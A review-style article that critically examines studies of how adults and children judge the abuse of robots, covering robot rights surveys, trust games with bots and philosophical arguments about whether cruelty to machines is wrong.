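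Brščić and colleagues designed this system to avoid abuse, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether adults will defend a robot. Children may behave near adults because they expect to be told off, whether or not the adults care about the robot. An adult who did step in might be thinking of the child's manners, the repair bill or the risk of someone getting hurt. Researchers could stage the same attack on a robot and on an ordinary machine, such as a ticket dispenser, and ask anyone who intervened what they were trying to protect.

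People also rally to support a robot after it has been attacked. Strangers helped HitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot, travel thousands of miles before vandals attacked it in 2015. IEEE Spectrum describes an outpouring of support. But supporters who had followed its journey may have been mourning the project as much as the robot, and posting a kind message is easier than confronting someone who is kicking a robot.

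## Do people judge robot abuse to be wrong, and for whose sake?

People who watch someone abuse a robot usually disapprove, at least if the robot looks somewhat human. In one study they disapproved about as much as when the victim was human, but another study found a large gap. Many of their reasons concern the owner's property, the abuser's character or the safety of people and animals, so their disapproval is poor evidence that they think the abuse wrongs the robot.

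### The same abuse of a robot and a human

In *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), online workers judged abuse of a robot to be about as unacceptable as the same abuse of a human. The study used footage made for a 2019 spoof by the video studio Corridor Digital, in which engineers insult, kick and finally shoot at Atlas, a humanoid robot. The studio had animated the robot from an actor's movements, so it had two versions of every scene, one with a human victim and one with a robot. Participants watched 14 clips of abuse from one version or the other and rated each act from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), where 2 meant "unacceptable" and 3 "frowned upon". The average was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

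The study's published statistics are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.4 points, so a modest difference is possible but a big one is unlikely. The researchers excluded 39 of their 166 participants because they had seen the video before or found the clips unrealistic. With everyone included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the difference was closer to statistical significance (*p* = 0.076).

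The human clips may also have been less shocking than real violence. The actor moved stiffly to imitate a robot, and 23 of the 34 people who found the clips unrealistic had watched the human version. Removing them should have reduced the problem, but other viewers may have had milder doubts about whether anyone was getting hurt.

In two further clips, the victim fought back. Participants found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), although the movements were identical. Bartneck and Keijsers argue from this result that people condemned the earlier abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike. They reason that if people objected only to violence itself, they would have judged both victims' retaliation alike.

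The ratings of the retaliation clips can't show why people object to violence against robots, because those ratings measure how people judge a robot that attacks humans. Someone who thinks bullying is always a sign of bad character could still find an angry robot more alarming than an angry man.

Bartneck and Keijsers also suggest that people may grant robots protection from harm but no right to defend themselves, much as many people do with animals. They cite interviews by Kahn and colleagues with 15-year-olds who had met a humanoid robot called Robovie. Just over half thought it was wrong to hurt the robot by shutting it in a closet, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it.

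### A taser pointed at a robot

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, found that people judged threatening a human to be much more wrong than threatening a robot. They showed each of 253 people one computer-generated picture of a hand holding out either a taser or a flower to a human or robotic face. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), threatening the human with the taser scored 2.29 and threatening the robot scored 3.63, just below the midpoint of 4.

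The two studies may disagree because they showed people different things. In the Atlas clips, a group of men gang up on their victim and call it useless, so viewers learn about the bullies. The picture shows only a hand, and viewers may not know whether a taser does anything to a robot. If people condemn robot abuse mainly for what it reveals about the abuser, the longer clips should narrow the gap between how they judge abuse of humans and abuse of robots. Nobody has tested this by showing the same act while varying how much viewers learn about the abuser.

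A robot's purpose also affects how people judge its abuse. PsyPost's *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots* describes research in which people assigned less blame and punishment for assaulting a "sex robot" than for assaulting a "social robot". They may have seen the sex robot as less of a victim, or thought the attacker was using it roughly as its makers intended.

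### Guilt and anger at three robots

Few studies of onlookers measure guilt, but one did. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) both describe 201 online participants who each watched one of three 35-second videos of people mistreating a robot. The two papers evidently report the same study, since the participants' average age, the numbers of men and women, and the overall anger score are identical.

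In the first video, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kick and push a two-legged robot or a humanoid one, making it stumble and fall. These were the average ratings:

| | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |

The overall average for guilt was 3.09. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* doesn't give the length of the scale, so it is hard to say whether this is high. Viewers reported less guilt than anger with every robot, which makes sense because someone else was doing the kicking.

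Of the two more humanlike robots, only the two-legged one made viewers feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, according to the paper's table. The paper states that the humanoid did too, but that difference of 0.45 has a 95% range from −0.13 to 1.04, which includes zero.

The "guilt" score is also hard to interpret because it combines ratings of "guilty" and "ashamed" and can't separate them. The researchers interpret it as discomfort at having watched passively. One viewer did report feeling guilty about the treatment of a robot that seemed defenceless, like a child or an animal. But another felt "ashamed" to belong to the human race, which is a reaction to other people's conduct.

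The study also can't show that the robots' looks caused the differences. The people who attacked the humanlike robots laughed while kicking them, but the spider's attacker worked methodically, as if running a test. Viewers might have been just as angry if a laughing crowd had kicked the spider. A fairer comparison would keep the attackers' behavior the same and change only the robot, as the Atlas clips did.

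Results differed slightly when software read viewers' faces through their webcams. The software detected an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer for the two-legged robot, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Most viewers must have shown none, so the averages depend on a small number of expressive people.

### Four reasons to object

Participants also explained in their own words whether the treatment was morally acceptable. Those who objected gave four main kinds of reason:

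- The robot suffers, or deserves the protection that a living thing would. Some viewers compared the abuse to torturing an animal.
- The owner loses something valuable. One viewer called the destruction of the spider wasteful and disrespectful to property.
- The abuser shows bad character. Several said that there is something wrong with a person who bullies a thing that can't fight back.
- Cruelty may spread. Someone who gets used to kicking a humanoid may go on to mistreat animals or people.

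Only the first reason makes the robot a moral patient, and an objection to the abuser's character doesn't require a victim at all.

Answers that sound like the fourth reason sometimes belong with the third. A viewer who expects someone who kicks robots to treat people badly may mean that kicking robots makes a person cruel, or only that it shows the person is already cruel. In the second case, stopping the abuse would hide a warning sign without protecting anyone.

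Yang and colleagues describe how people's reasons varied with the robot, though they don't report how many people gave each reason. Viewers of the spider robot mostly said that its treatment wasn't a moral issue because it was a machine without feelings, and they thought property law protected it well enough. With the more humanlike robots, viewers talked much more about the character of the people in the video. Many said both that the robot felt nothing and that the treatment was cruel.

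The researchers also split participants by how far they put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Those who put care and fairness far ahead condemned the abuse of humanlike robots more strongly and worried more about its effect on society, while the others were more divided and tended to criticise the abusers' decency. But the researchers found no sign in the anger ratings that the two groups reacted differently to the robots, so moral outlook may affect how people explain their objection more than whether they object.

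People can give reasons that concern the robot itself when a researcher asks for them. Banks showed 442 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, a robot introducing itself, then asked them to describe how humans might treat it well or badly. Bad treatment included damaging its body or corrupting its data, and good treatment included affirming it as a person or worshipping it. Banks concludes that people see a robot as open to moral treatment when they play down the boundary between humans and machines. However, the survey's premise that robots "might experience the world" encourages respondents to play down that boundary.

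### How harm makes people see a mind

People may think a robot suffers partly because it was abused. Beliefs about whether something has a mind can shape judgments about whether hurting it is wrong, and *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) found that the influence can also run the other way. In four experiments, people who learned of deliberate harm to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state attributed more of a mind to the victim than people who did not.

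The experiments used a story about a social robot called George. Its caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly oils its circuits in one version and stabs its sensors with a scalpel in the other. The proposed explanation is that people think of a wrong as something one party does to another, so when they see a culprit but no obvious victim, they suppose that the thing being mistreated can feel.

If this is right, people may attribute feelings to a character partly because they already think it is wrong to harm it. Perceived feelings may therefore only partly explain why Gray and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to harm characters they thought could feel. People may also be more inclined to say that a robot feels pain if researchers ask them after showing a video of it being abused, rather than before.

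In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the George experiment with 429 people, and then with 677 people using a revised story. Harm again made people more inclined to think that the robot could feel pain. They found no evidence that this effect was stronger for a robot that could detect and display emotions than for one described as having no emotional abilities.

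People who read about the abuse perceived more pain in George, and people who perceived more pain also attributed more of a mind to the robot overall. But among people who perceived the same amount of pain, those who had read about the abuse attributed less of a mind to it. Wieringa and colleagues infer that harm both humanises and dehumanises a robot. That conclusion relies on mediation analysis and has the same weakness as the guilt studies, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much pain participants perceived.

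The main effect also has a simpler possible explanation. Readers expect the details of a story to make sense, so if a man who knows the robot well keeps stabbing its sensors out of spite, they may reasonably conclude that in this story the robot minds being stabbed. The revised version even emphasised that Dr Richardson knew his actions were harmful to the robot. If readers are inferring this from the text, the effect might disappear when people watch a real robot whose workings they understand.

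Küster and Swiderska's pictures avoid some of this problem because they include no description of the robot. Half of the faces had a burn on one side. Participants attributed more pain and more of a mind to burned faces overall, but whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the theory, which gives the culprit's bad intentions a central role. A wound may make people think about pain regardless of who or what caused it.

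The effect was also small for the robot. When the hand held a taser, agreement that the robot could feel pain averaged 2.77 out of 7 with the burn and 2.19 without it, compared with 5.30 for the burned human. People who saw the burned robot still mostly disagreed that it could feel pain, though less firmly. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, with the human faces left out, the burn's effect on the robot's perceived mind (about 0.2 points) could easily be chance.

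In a fifth experiment, Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed less of a mind to a conscious human who had been harmed. They link this to the way people dehumanise victims. Küster and Swiderska expected the same result for their human faces, but the burn raised the human's perceived mind too.

Harm may not be necessary for people to see more of a mind in a robot. Tanibe and colleagues, in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (2017), found that imagining helping a robot also had this effect. Perhaps any morally charged treatment draws attention to what the recipient might be experiencing.

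As with the children in Osaka, seeing a mind in a robot doesn't guarantee better treatment. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel found in 2021 that people who explicitly attributed a mind to a robot were no less likely to mistreat it.

### Is it wrong to be cruel to something that feels nothing?

Philosophers have developed the two reasons that don't depend on the robot's feelings. The argument that cruelty spreads goes back to Kant's case against cruelty to animals. Kant thought that people owe nothing to animals, so philosophers call the duty not to be cruel to them indirect. An indirect duty is one we owe to one being about how we treat another.

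Kate Darling, who ran the experiments with mallets and toy robots, applied the argument to robots in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some robots move and cry out much as animals and people do when they are in pain.
2. A person who gets used to ignoring these signs in a robot becomes less sensitive to them in animals and people.
3. We owe it to animals and people not to become callous towards them.
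4. So we should not abuse lifelike robots, even if they feel nothing.

The second step is the argument's weak point. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, objects that this step is an empirical claim about whether fantasy shapes behavior, and that researchers have disagreed about similar claims for decades. Many social psychologists believe that violent media make people more violent. Critics reply that the spread of such media has had no visible effect on national rates of violent crime. An argument against robot abuse that relies on this claim will persuade only people who already believe it.

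One reply is to drop the claim about consequences and object instead to what the abuse shows about the abuser. Sparrow does this by drawing on virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. On this view, a vice consists partly of thoughts, feelings and fantasies, so someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot is already cruel, even if they never hurt a living thing. In one of Sparrow's examples, a man speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. Many people would call this racist without first asking how he treats his neighbours.

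This version of the argument covers fewer cases than Kant's. An engineer who kicks a robot dog to demonstrate its balance isn't taking pleasure in cruelty, and neither were the reluctant participants who gave a robot electric shocks because an experimenter insisted. If Kant's claim about habits is true, their conduct might still dull their sensitivity to suffering, but it doesn't express a cruel character.

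Sparrow also argues that cruelty to a robot is a real vice even though kindness to one is not a real virtue. Someone who cuddles a robot dog and gives it treats every day deserves no praise for it. Sparrow compares this with failed attempts to do good or harm. A hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us doubt how much the person wanted to help. Virtue, unlike vice, also requires practical wisdom, including an understanding of how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness.

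There are exceptions. A person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, and a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal can be kind to it. Sparrow notes that audiences at talks often seem to share these intuitions, but has not tested how many people do.

Wieringa and colleagues' experiments confirm that people judge others' character by how they treat robots. Participants thought Dr Richardson was less inclined to help and care for others if he harmed the robot George than if he treated it kindly. This comparison can't test Sparrow's asymmetry, because cruelty may have lowered participants' opinion of him, kindness may have raised it, or both. Researchers would need a third version in which he neither helps nor harms the robot to separate these effects. In the first experiment, he also acted out of envy of the robot's creator, which gave participants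 another reason to distrust him.

### Does cruelty to robots spread to people?

Many participants believe that robot abusers are dangerous and assume that the abuse makes them so, but these beliefs are not evidence that it does. Wieringa and colleagues describe the research on such a link as new and the evidence as scarce. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, raise the possibility that in the future military robots could change attitudes to killing, and sex robots could change attitudes to women.

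Sparrow gives one reason to think that cruelty to robots might carry over to the rest of life, despite the lack of direct evidence. People who build robots to teach children or encourage good habits already assume that what someone does with a robot affects how they behave elsewhere, so they can't consistently rule this out for cruelty. The effect could still be small, since a child might learn vocabulary from a robot without coming to treat people the way they treat the robot.

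In the most relevant experiments, reported in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when people saw social and emotional abilities in AI, they came to see other humans as less human and became more willing to treat them badly. This proposed effect doesn't require anyone to have been cruel to a machine. The suggested cause is that people who see machines and humans as more alike may lower their view of humans as well as raise their view of machines.

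This matters for the proposal in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* that designers give humanlike features to robots likely to be abused. Such features might protect the robot but also make people slightly worse to one another. Kant's argument suggests instead that protecting a lifelike robot also protects people. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by assigning people to treat a robot kindly, treat it rudely or have no contact with it for several weeks, and then observing how they treat a stranger who needs help.

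### Do people punish those who won't share with a bot?

Ratings cost nothing, so a better test of a moral norm is whether people will pay to enforce it. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, with online workers playing for real money. One player, the Helper, can keep a sum or split it equally with a Beneficiary who has nothing. A Punisher watches and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half. In some groups, a Trustor who knows what the Helper did then decides how much to invest with them. The researchers triple the investment, and the Helper chooses how much to give back.

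The Beneficiary was either a human or a bot, while the Helper, Punisher and Trustor in these groups were all human. These were the results, with trust measured as the share of their money that Trustors invested:

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Trust in Helpers who shared | 68% | 63% |
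| Trust in Helpers who did not share | 14% | 27% |

People punish others for not sharing with a bot, but only a little more than half as often as for not sharing with a human. With around 300 people in each role, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The norm of sharing still applies to bots, but it seems weaker.

It is less clear whether the 27% objected to the Helper wronging the bot or to greed in general. In a separate survey of 299 people, participants tended to disagree that bots feel a desire for money (an average rating of about 26 out of 100) but to agree that bots behave *as if* they wanted it (65). Concern for the bot's owner is an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 3,833 participants whose written reasons the researchers analysed mentioned the experimenters' welfare.

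Helpers seem to have seen the choice as more of a moral one when the Beneficiary was human. In that case, 47% referred to principles such as ethics or morality when explaining their decision, compared with 21% when the Beneficiary was a bot. Makovi and colleagues think that many people share with bots to show other humans that they are trustworthy, and the trust ratings suggest that this works. Helpers who shared with a bot were trusted almost as much as those who shared with a human, and the difference was not statistically significant.

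Trustors gave people nearly full credit for generosity to a bot but were more forgiving of selfishness towards one, which is the reverse of what Sparrow's asymmetry might lead one to expect. The cases are not quite parallel, because keeping money from a bot isn't cruel, and Trustors were choosing an investment, not praising anyone. Still, the result suggests that people can treat kindness to a machine as a sign of good character even when they know the machine has no use for it.

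Trustors invested 21 percentage points more in Punishers who punished a Helper for being selfish towards a human than in those who did not. When the Beneficiary was a bot, the difference was only 5 points, so a Punisher who wanted to look good had less reason to defend a bot.

Punishment depended heavily on the bot's role. When a bot was the Helper and kept the money from a human, 42% of Punishers punished it, not significantly different from the 48% who punished a selfish human. As in the studies of revenge on unfair algorithms, people held a machine to roughly the same standard as a human when it did wrong, but were less ready to defend it when someone else wronged it.

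Some of the leniency may come from uncertainty about what others think. In another study, participants underestimated how many people believed that Helpers should share, and those who perceived more agreement distinguished more sharply between Helpers who shared and those who did not. Makovi and colleagues then told some Trustors that a majority favoured sharing. In one experiment, this increased the extra trust that human Helpers earned by sharing with a bot from 37 to 46 percentage points, but an earlier experiment had found no such effect for human Helpers. The researchers analysed only participants who believed the message, who made up 78% of the sample in the later experiment. People who believe that most others favour sharing with bots may already have been more inclined to trust those who do.

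## Which machines receive moral concern, and from whom?

Most people don't yet regard existing AI systems as moral patients, but many think it would be wrong to treat a robot cruelly. People show more concern for a machine that expresses emotions, acts on moral judgements and has a humanlike body. Young children show far more concern for robots than teenagers do. The percentages need careful reading because small changes in a question alter what a "yes" means.

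### How many people think an AI can feel?

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from 1,099 American adults who took part in November and December 2024 and closely matched the national population. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs (ones able to have feelings and experiences) already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether they are possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure.

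About one American in six believes that some machine can already feel, but we can't infer from this how they think people should treat it. In the same sample, 90% ate meat, and most of those who did presumably believe that animals can feel.

The large "not sure" groups make these answers sensitive to wording. Another AIMS question begins "If you had to guess" and asks how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient. Americans typically expect this within two to five years, even though only about a third say sentient AI is possible. Perhaps some people give a number because they are told to guess, when they would otherwise say they don't know.

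The survey's agreement percentages also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". For example, if 400 people out of 1,000 agree with a statement, 300 disagree and 300 have no opinion, the reported agreement is 57% (400 out of 700), although only 40% of the whole sample agreed. The method is reasonable, but it can make a minority look like a majority on a topic that many people have never thought about.

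In the 2024 sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. That support isn't clear evidence of either concern for AI or hostility toward it, since someone might want a ban because a sentient machine could suffer or because it could be dangerous.

Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. Only 57% of them supported the ban, and 11% thought that sentient AI already exists. They also scored lower on an index of moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51, compared with 2.94 in the national sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. Experiments that recruit on Prolific may therefore understate the population's concern for AI, and researchers can't easily correct for this bias.

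### Eleven rights for robots

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 American online workers about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might have, including the rights to own assets, enter contracts, speak freely and receive pay. On average, participants opposed all but the right against cruel treatment and punishment. They opposed the right to own assets and the right to life most strongly. Their answers did not clearly differ between robots and AI programs.

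People can consistently oppose cruelty to a robot and still let its owner switch it off. Many people similarly oppose cruelty to farm animals but accept killing them. Respondents may also have a different reason for each answer. The right against cruelty comes from Kate Darling's argument that cruelty to robots may lead to cruelty to people, and respondents who accept this argument could support the right without thinking that a robot can be wronged.

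Each participant saw every right phrased in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- **Indirect**, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs."
- **Direct**, such as "Robots should receive payment for their work."
- **Explicit**, such as "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work."

Some rights received more support when phrased indirectly. One explanation is that the indirect phrasing only limits what people may do. A respondent can agree that nobody should destroy a working AI program if their only concern is for the users who depend on it, but to agree with the explicit phrasing, they must accept that the program itself holds a right.

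After giving their first answers, participants spent an average of 98 seconds reading one of four sets of cards about legal rights, then answered again. The most effective set gave examples of non-human things that have legal rights, such as the Whanganui River in New Zealand. It raised average support by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2. A set about women, slaves and children, whose rights the law has limited, raised it by only 0.13. No group read something irrelevant, so some of the change may come from answering twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. But these effects should have been about equal in all four groups, so they probably explain no more than the smallest increase.

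The examples of non-human rights holders had the most effect on participants' views of the rights to sue and be sued, enter contracts and hold assets. Companies already have these rights, though nobody thinks a company can suffer. Participants seem to have learned that legal rights can be a practical arrangement, which is different from seeing robots as moral patients. Even after reading the cards, they still opposed the same ten rights on average.

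Participants over 34 were more opposed than younger ones, and conservatives were more opposed than liberals and moderates. Lima and colleagues repeated the survey with 164 people who resembled the American population in age, gender and region, and support for the rights followed a similar order. They didn't compare overall levels of support, which Pauketat and colleagues found online samples can misrepresent.

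### What a conjoint experiment measures

A conjoint experiment tests which traits matter most by having people choose repeatedly between two profiles that vary in many traits at once, such as emotion, intelligence and appearance. Researchers could instead test each trait separately, for example by describing an emotional robot to one group and an unemotional robot to another, but this would take many experiments and the results would be hard to compare.

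Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, ran one with 1,163 Americans on Prolific. It worked like this:

1. Each participant saw two "artificial beings" side by side in a table that described them by seven traits, out of 11 in the study. One being might cooperate with humans "to a great extent" and express emotions "not at all", for example.
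2. The participant chose which being it would be "more morally wrong for you to harm".
3. The participant did this 13 times, and a computer drew new levels for the traits each time.
4. The researchers compared how often participants chose beings with different levels of a trait.

Suppose participants chose 39% of the beings that didn't express emotions and 61% of those that expressed them a great deal. Because the computer assigned the traits at random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect. The difference of 22 percentage points is therefore the effect of expressing emotions, averaged over all combinations of the other traits. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect.

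With 30,238 profiles in total, the estimates were quite precise, with a margin of error of about two and a half points or less. This is how much each trait raised the chance that participants would choose a being as more wrong to harm:

| Trait | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
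| Has a humanlike body, rather than none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | 8.4 |

Except for the humanlike body, the figures compare "to a great extent" with "not at all", or with "somewhat" for intelligence. A robot-like body added only 6.6 points compared with no body. Participants were also 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being that worked for a business, provided entertainment or was the subject of experiments than one that provided companionship.

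Expressing emotions was among the features that most increased moral concern for a machine, but so was acting on moral judgements, which is a sign of agency rather than feeling. Trying to avoid damage, which looks like a sign of pain, had only about half as much effect. These results only partly fit the standard account of mind perception, on which people should care most about signs that a machine can feel. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and grant it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well.

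There are simpler explanations too. People may think it is worse to harm someone good than someone bad, whether human or machine. A cooperative machine with good morals is also useful, so harming it would hurt the people it helps. But when the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, they mostly gave reasons about the AIs themselves, and nearly half said they had chosen the AI that seemed more human.

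The main limitation is that participants had to choose one of the two beings in every pair. Someone who thinks that harming an AI is no worse than harming a rock would still have picked one, perhaps the one more like a person. The results therefore rank the traits, but they can't show how wrong people think it is to harm an AI, or whether they think it is wrong at all.

### Would people let humans die to save a robot?

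A dilemma can test how much weight people give a robot's feelings when human lives are at stake. In research described in LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), Sari Nijssen of Radboud University, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that clearly looked like a machine. Some participants first read a neutral story about the individual, while others read one that gave it human qualities, such as compassion or its own thoughts and experiences.

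Participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but they were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more human it seemed, especially if the story described it as having feelings. According to LMU, many of those who read about the robot's emotions would have sacrificed the injured people rather than the robot. Paulus concludes that participants gave the robot "a certain moral status".

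"Many" could mean anything from a sizeable minority to a large majority. Some people also refuse in principle to sacrifice one individual for others, so their refusal doesn't mean they value a robot's life above several human lives. But this reluctance should be the same after a neutral story, so it can't explain why the emotional story made a difference. Liking the robot might explain it, since a compassionate character is easier to like than an anonymous casualty.

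The experiment shows how people respond to a story in which a robot has feelings, but they might not believe that a real robot has them. This may explain why the participants seem so protective when most people in Lima and colleagues' survey rejected a robot's right to life.

In IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?*, Nijssen says children were more willing to share stickers with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, whatever it looked like. Adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but its appearance made them distrust it when their own lives needed saving.

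### A robot in a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a talking humanoid robot. It showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A researcher then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark, but the researcher put it in anyway. Afterwards, the children answered detailed questions about the robot.

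A hidden operator was controlling Robovie, though 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone nearby was doing so. In interviews straight afterwards, 54% said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. For comparison, 98% objected to doing this to a person and none objected to doing it to a broom. The figure of 54% covers all three ages, and the 15-year-olds were much less likely to object:

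| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Robovie should receive pay for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To pass, children had to object, say it would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. Only 31% passed for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. Since a quarter of the children failed even for a person, 31% probably understates how many thought the researcher had wronged Robovie.

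To remove human interests from the question, the interviewers also asked children to imagine aliens coming to an Earth where only robots like Robovie are left. 72% said it would be wrong for the aliens to shut Robovie in a warehouse for a few years, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. Since no humans are left to lose property or become callous, these objections more likely reflect concern for the robot itself.

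More children objected when there were no humans, perhaps because the harms were worse, with the robot spending a few years in a warehouse rather than a short time in a closet. The children may also have thought that the researcher had a right to put away the laboratory's robot but that the aliens did not.

Some children cared about Robovie without seeing much of a mind in it. Eight of the 90 scored high on the moral questions but only moderate to low on those about its mental life and capacity for friendship. The reverse also occurs. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier study of online forums about AIBO, a robot dog, in which 60% of members attributed mental states to it but only 12% of postings treated it as having moral standing. Nobody had asked the forum members whether it was all right to mistreat the dog. When researchers asked children such questions, 76% gave answers that seemed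 to grant AIBO moral standing, though some may just have thought that throwing away an expensive toy was wasteful.

### Hitting a robot, a screen and a phone

*Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) describes a way to identify objections of that kind. In the study, 120 children talked to a character called Momo. For half of them, Momo was a toy robot about 12 inches tall with a smartphone for a face. The other half met the same character on the same phone, without the robot's body. A visitor then asked Momo a question five times, got the wrong answer every time, became frustrated and hit it on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

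Shen asked whether this was all right, and whether it would be all right to hit a person, a pet or a basic phone that couldn't talk. As in the Robovie study, the answer counted as a moral obligation to the target only if children also condemned the act in other cultures and gave a moral reason. The reason had to concern the target itself, so a child who said that Momo's owner would be sad didn't pass. The last three rows give the answers of children who met the robot:

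| Target | Ages 8–9: "not all right" | Ages 8–9: obligation to the target | Ages 14–15: "not all right" | Ages 14–15: obligation to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momo with a body | 100% | 93% | 90% | 43% |
| Momo on a screen | 100% | 47% | 57% | 17% |
| Person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic phone | 70% | 3% | 47% | 0% |

Most of the younger children said it was wrong to hit an ordinary phone, but only one thought it was wrong for the phone's sake. Similarly, 90% of the teenagers objected to hitting the robot, but fewer than half gave a reason that treated it as a moral patient. These answers are good evidence that a rating of wrongness alone can't show whether people see a robot as a victim.

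Both age groups were much more likely to recognise an obligation to Momo when it had a body. A body may make a character seem more real, but the type of harm may also matter. Hitting a robot on the head is a recognisable way to hurt it, whereas hitting a phone on a stand may seem to damage only the phone. Of the younger children who recognised an obligation, 36% mentioned physical harm to the robot and none mentioned physical harm to the character on the screen. The body might have mattered less if the visitor had insulted Momo instead.

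Some children thought that Momo's emotions were artificial but still mattered morally. One said that Momo had feelings "programmed into it" and that being mean would still make it sad. Seven of the 13 teenagers who recognised an obligation to the robot gave this kind of reason. When Shen used narrower criteria that excluded appeals to a capacity for emotion, the share of teenagers who met the criteria fell to 30% for the robot and 13% for the screen. The difference between the robot and the screen could be due to chance.

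Both studies found less concern among older children. They may have learned more about how machines work, or come to think that only living things have feelings. The trend may not continue into adulthood. Lima and colleagues found more opposition to robot rights among people over 34, but in the Cyberball experiment older adults were more likely to think it unfair to exclude an AI from the game.

### Do more people in Japan believe that robots feel?

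In the survey that Karpus and colleagues cite, more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can experience and express emotions. These are separate abilities, and respondents could say that a robot that smiles on cue expresses an emotion in some sense without thinking that it experiences anything.

A common explanation is Japan's tradition of animism, the belief that objects can have souls. Japanese pictures also often show humans and robots as partners, while Western ones tend to show them as strangers or opponents. But Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries such as the United States, Australia and France. One suggested reason is that people in Japan and Korea have seen more robots and know their limits.

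The two findings are compatible, because people can believe that something has feelings without liking it. But they count against the idea that Japanese culture makes people warmer toward robots in general. Karpus and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't always generalise, and animism alone can't explain why people in Japan would attribute more feeling to robots but view them less favourably.

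### Politeness, insults and guilt toward chatbots

Machines without a body received less concern in both Shen's study and the conjoint experiment. Chatbots have no body, but they can talk, and many can express and recognise emotions. If the effects in the conjoint experiment add up, expressing emotions (22.1 points) would more than make up for lacking a humanlike body (15.9 points). A chatbot that seems upset might then receive more concern than a humanlike robot that shows no emotion.

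Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people said "please" and "thank you" to voice assistants. These people may have done so out of habit, or to keep up good manners for those around them, rather than because they thought the assistant would mind rudeness.

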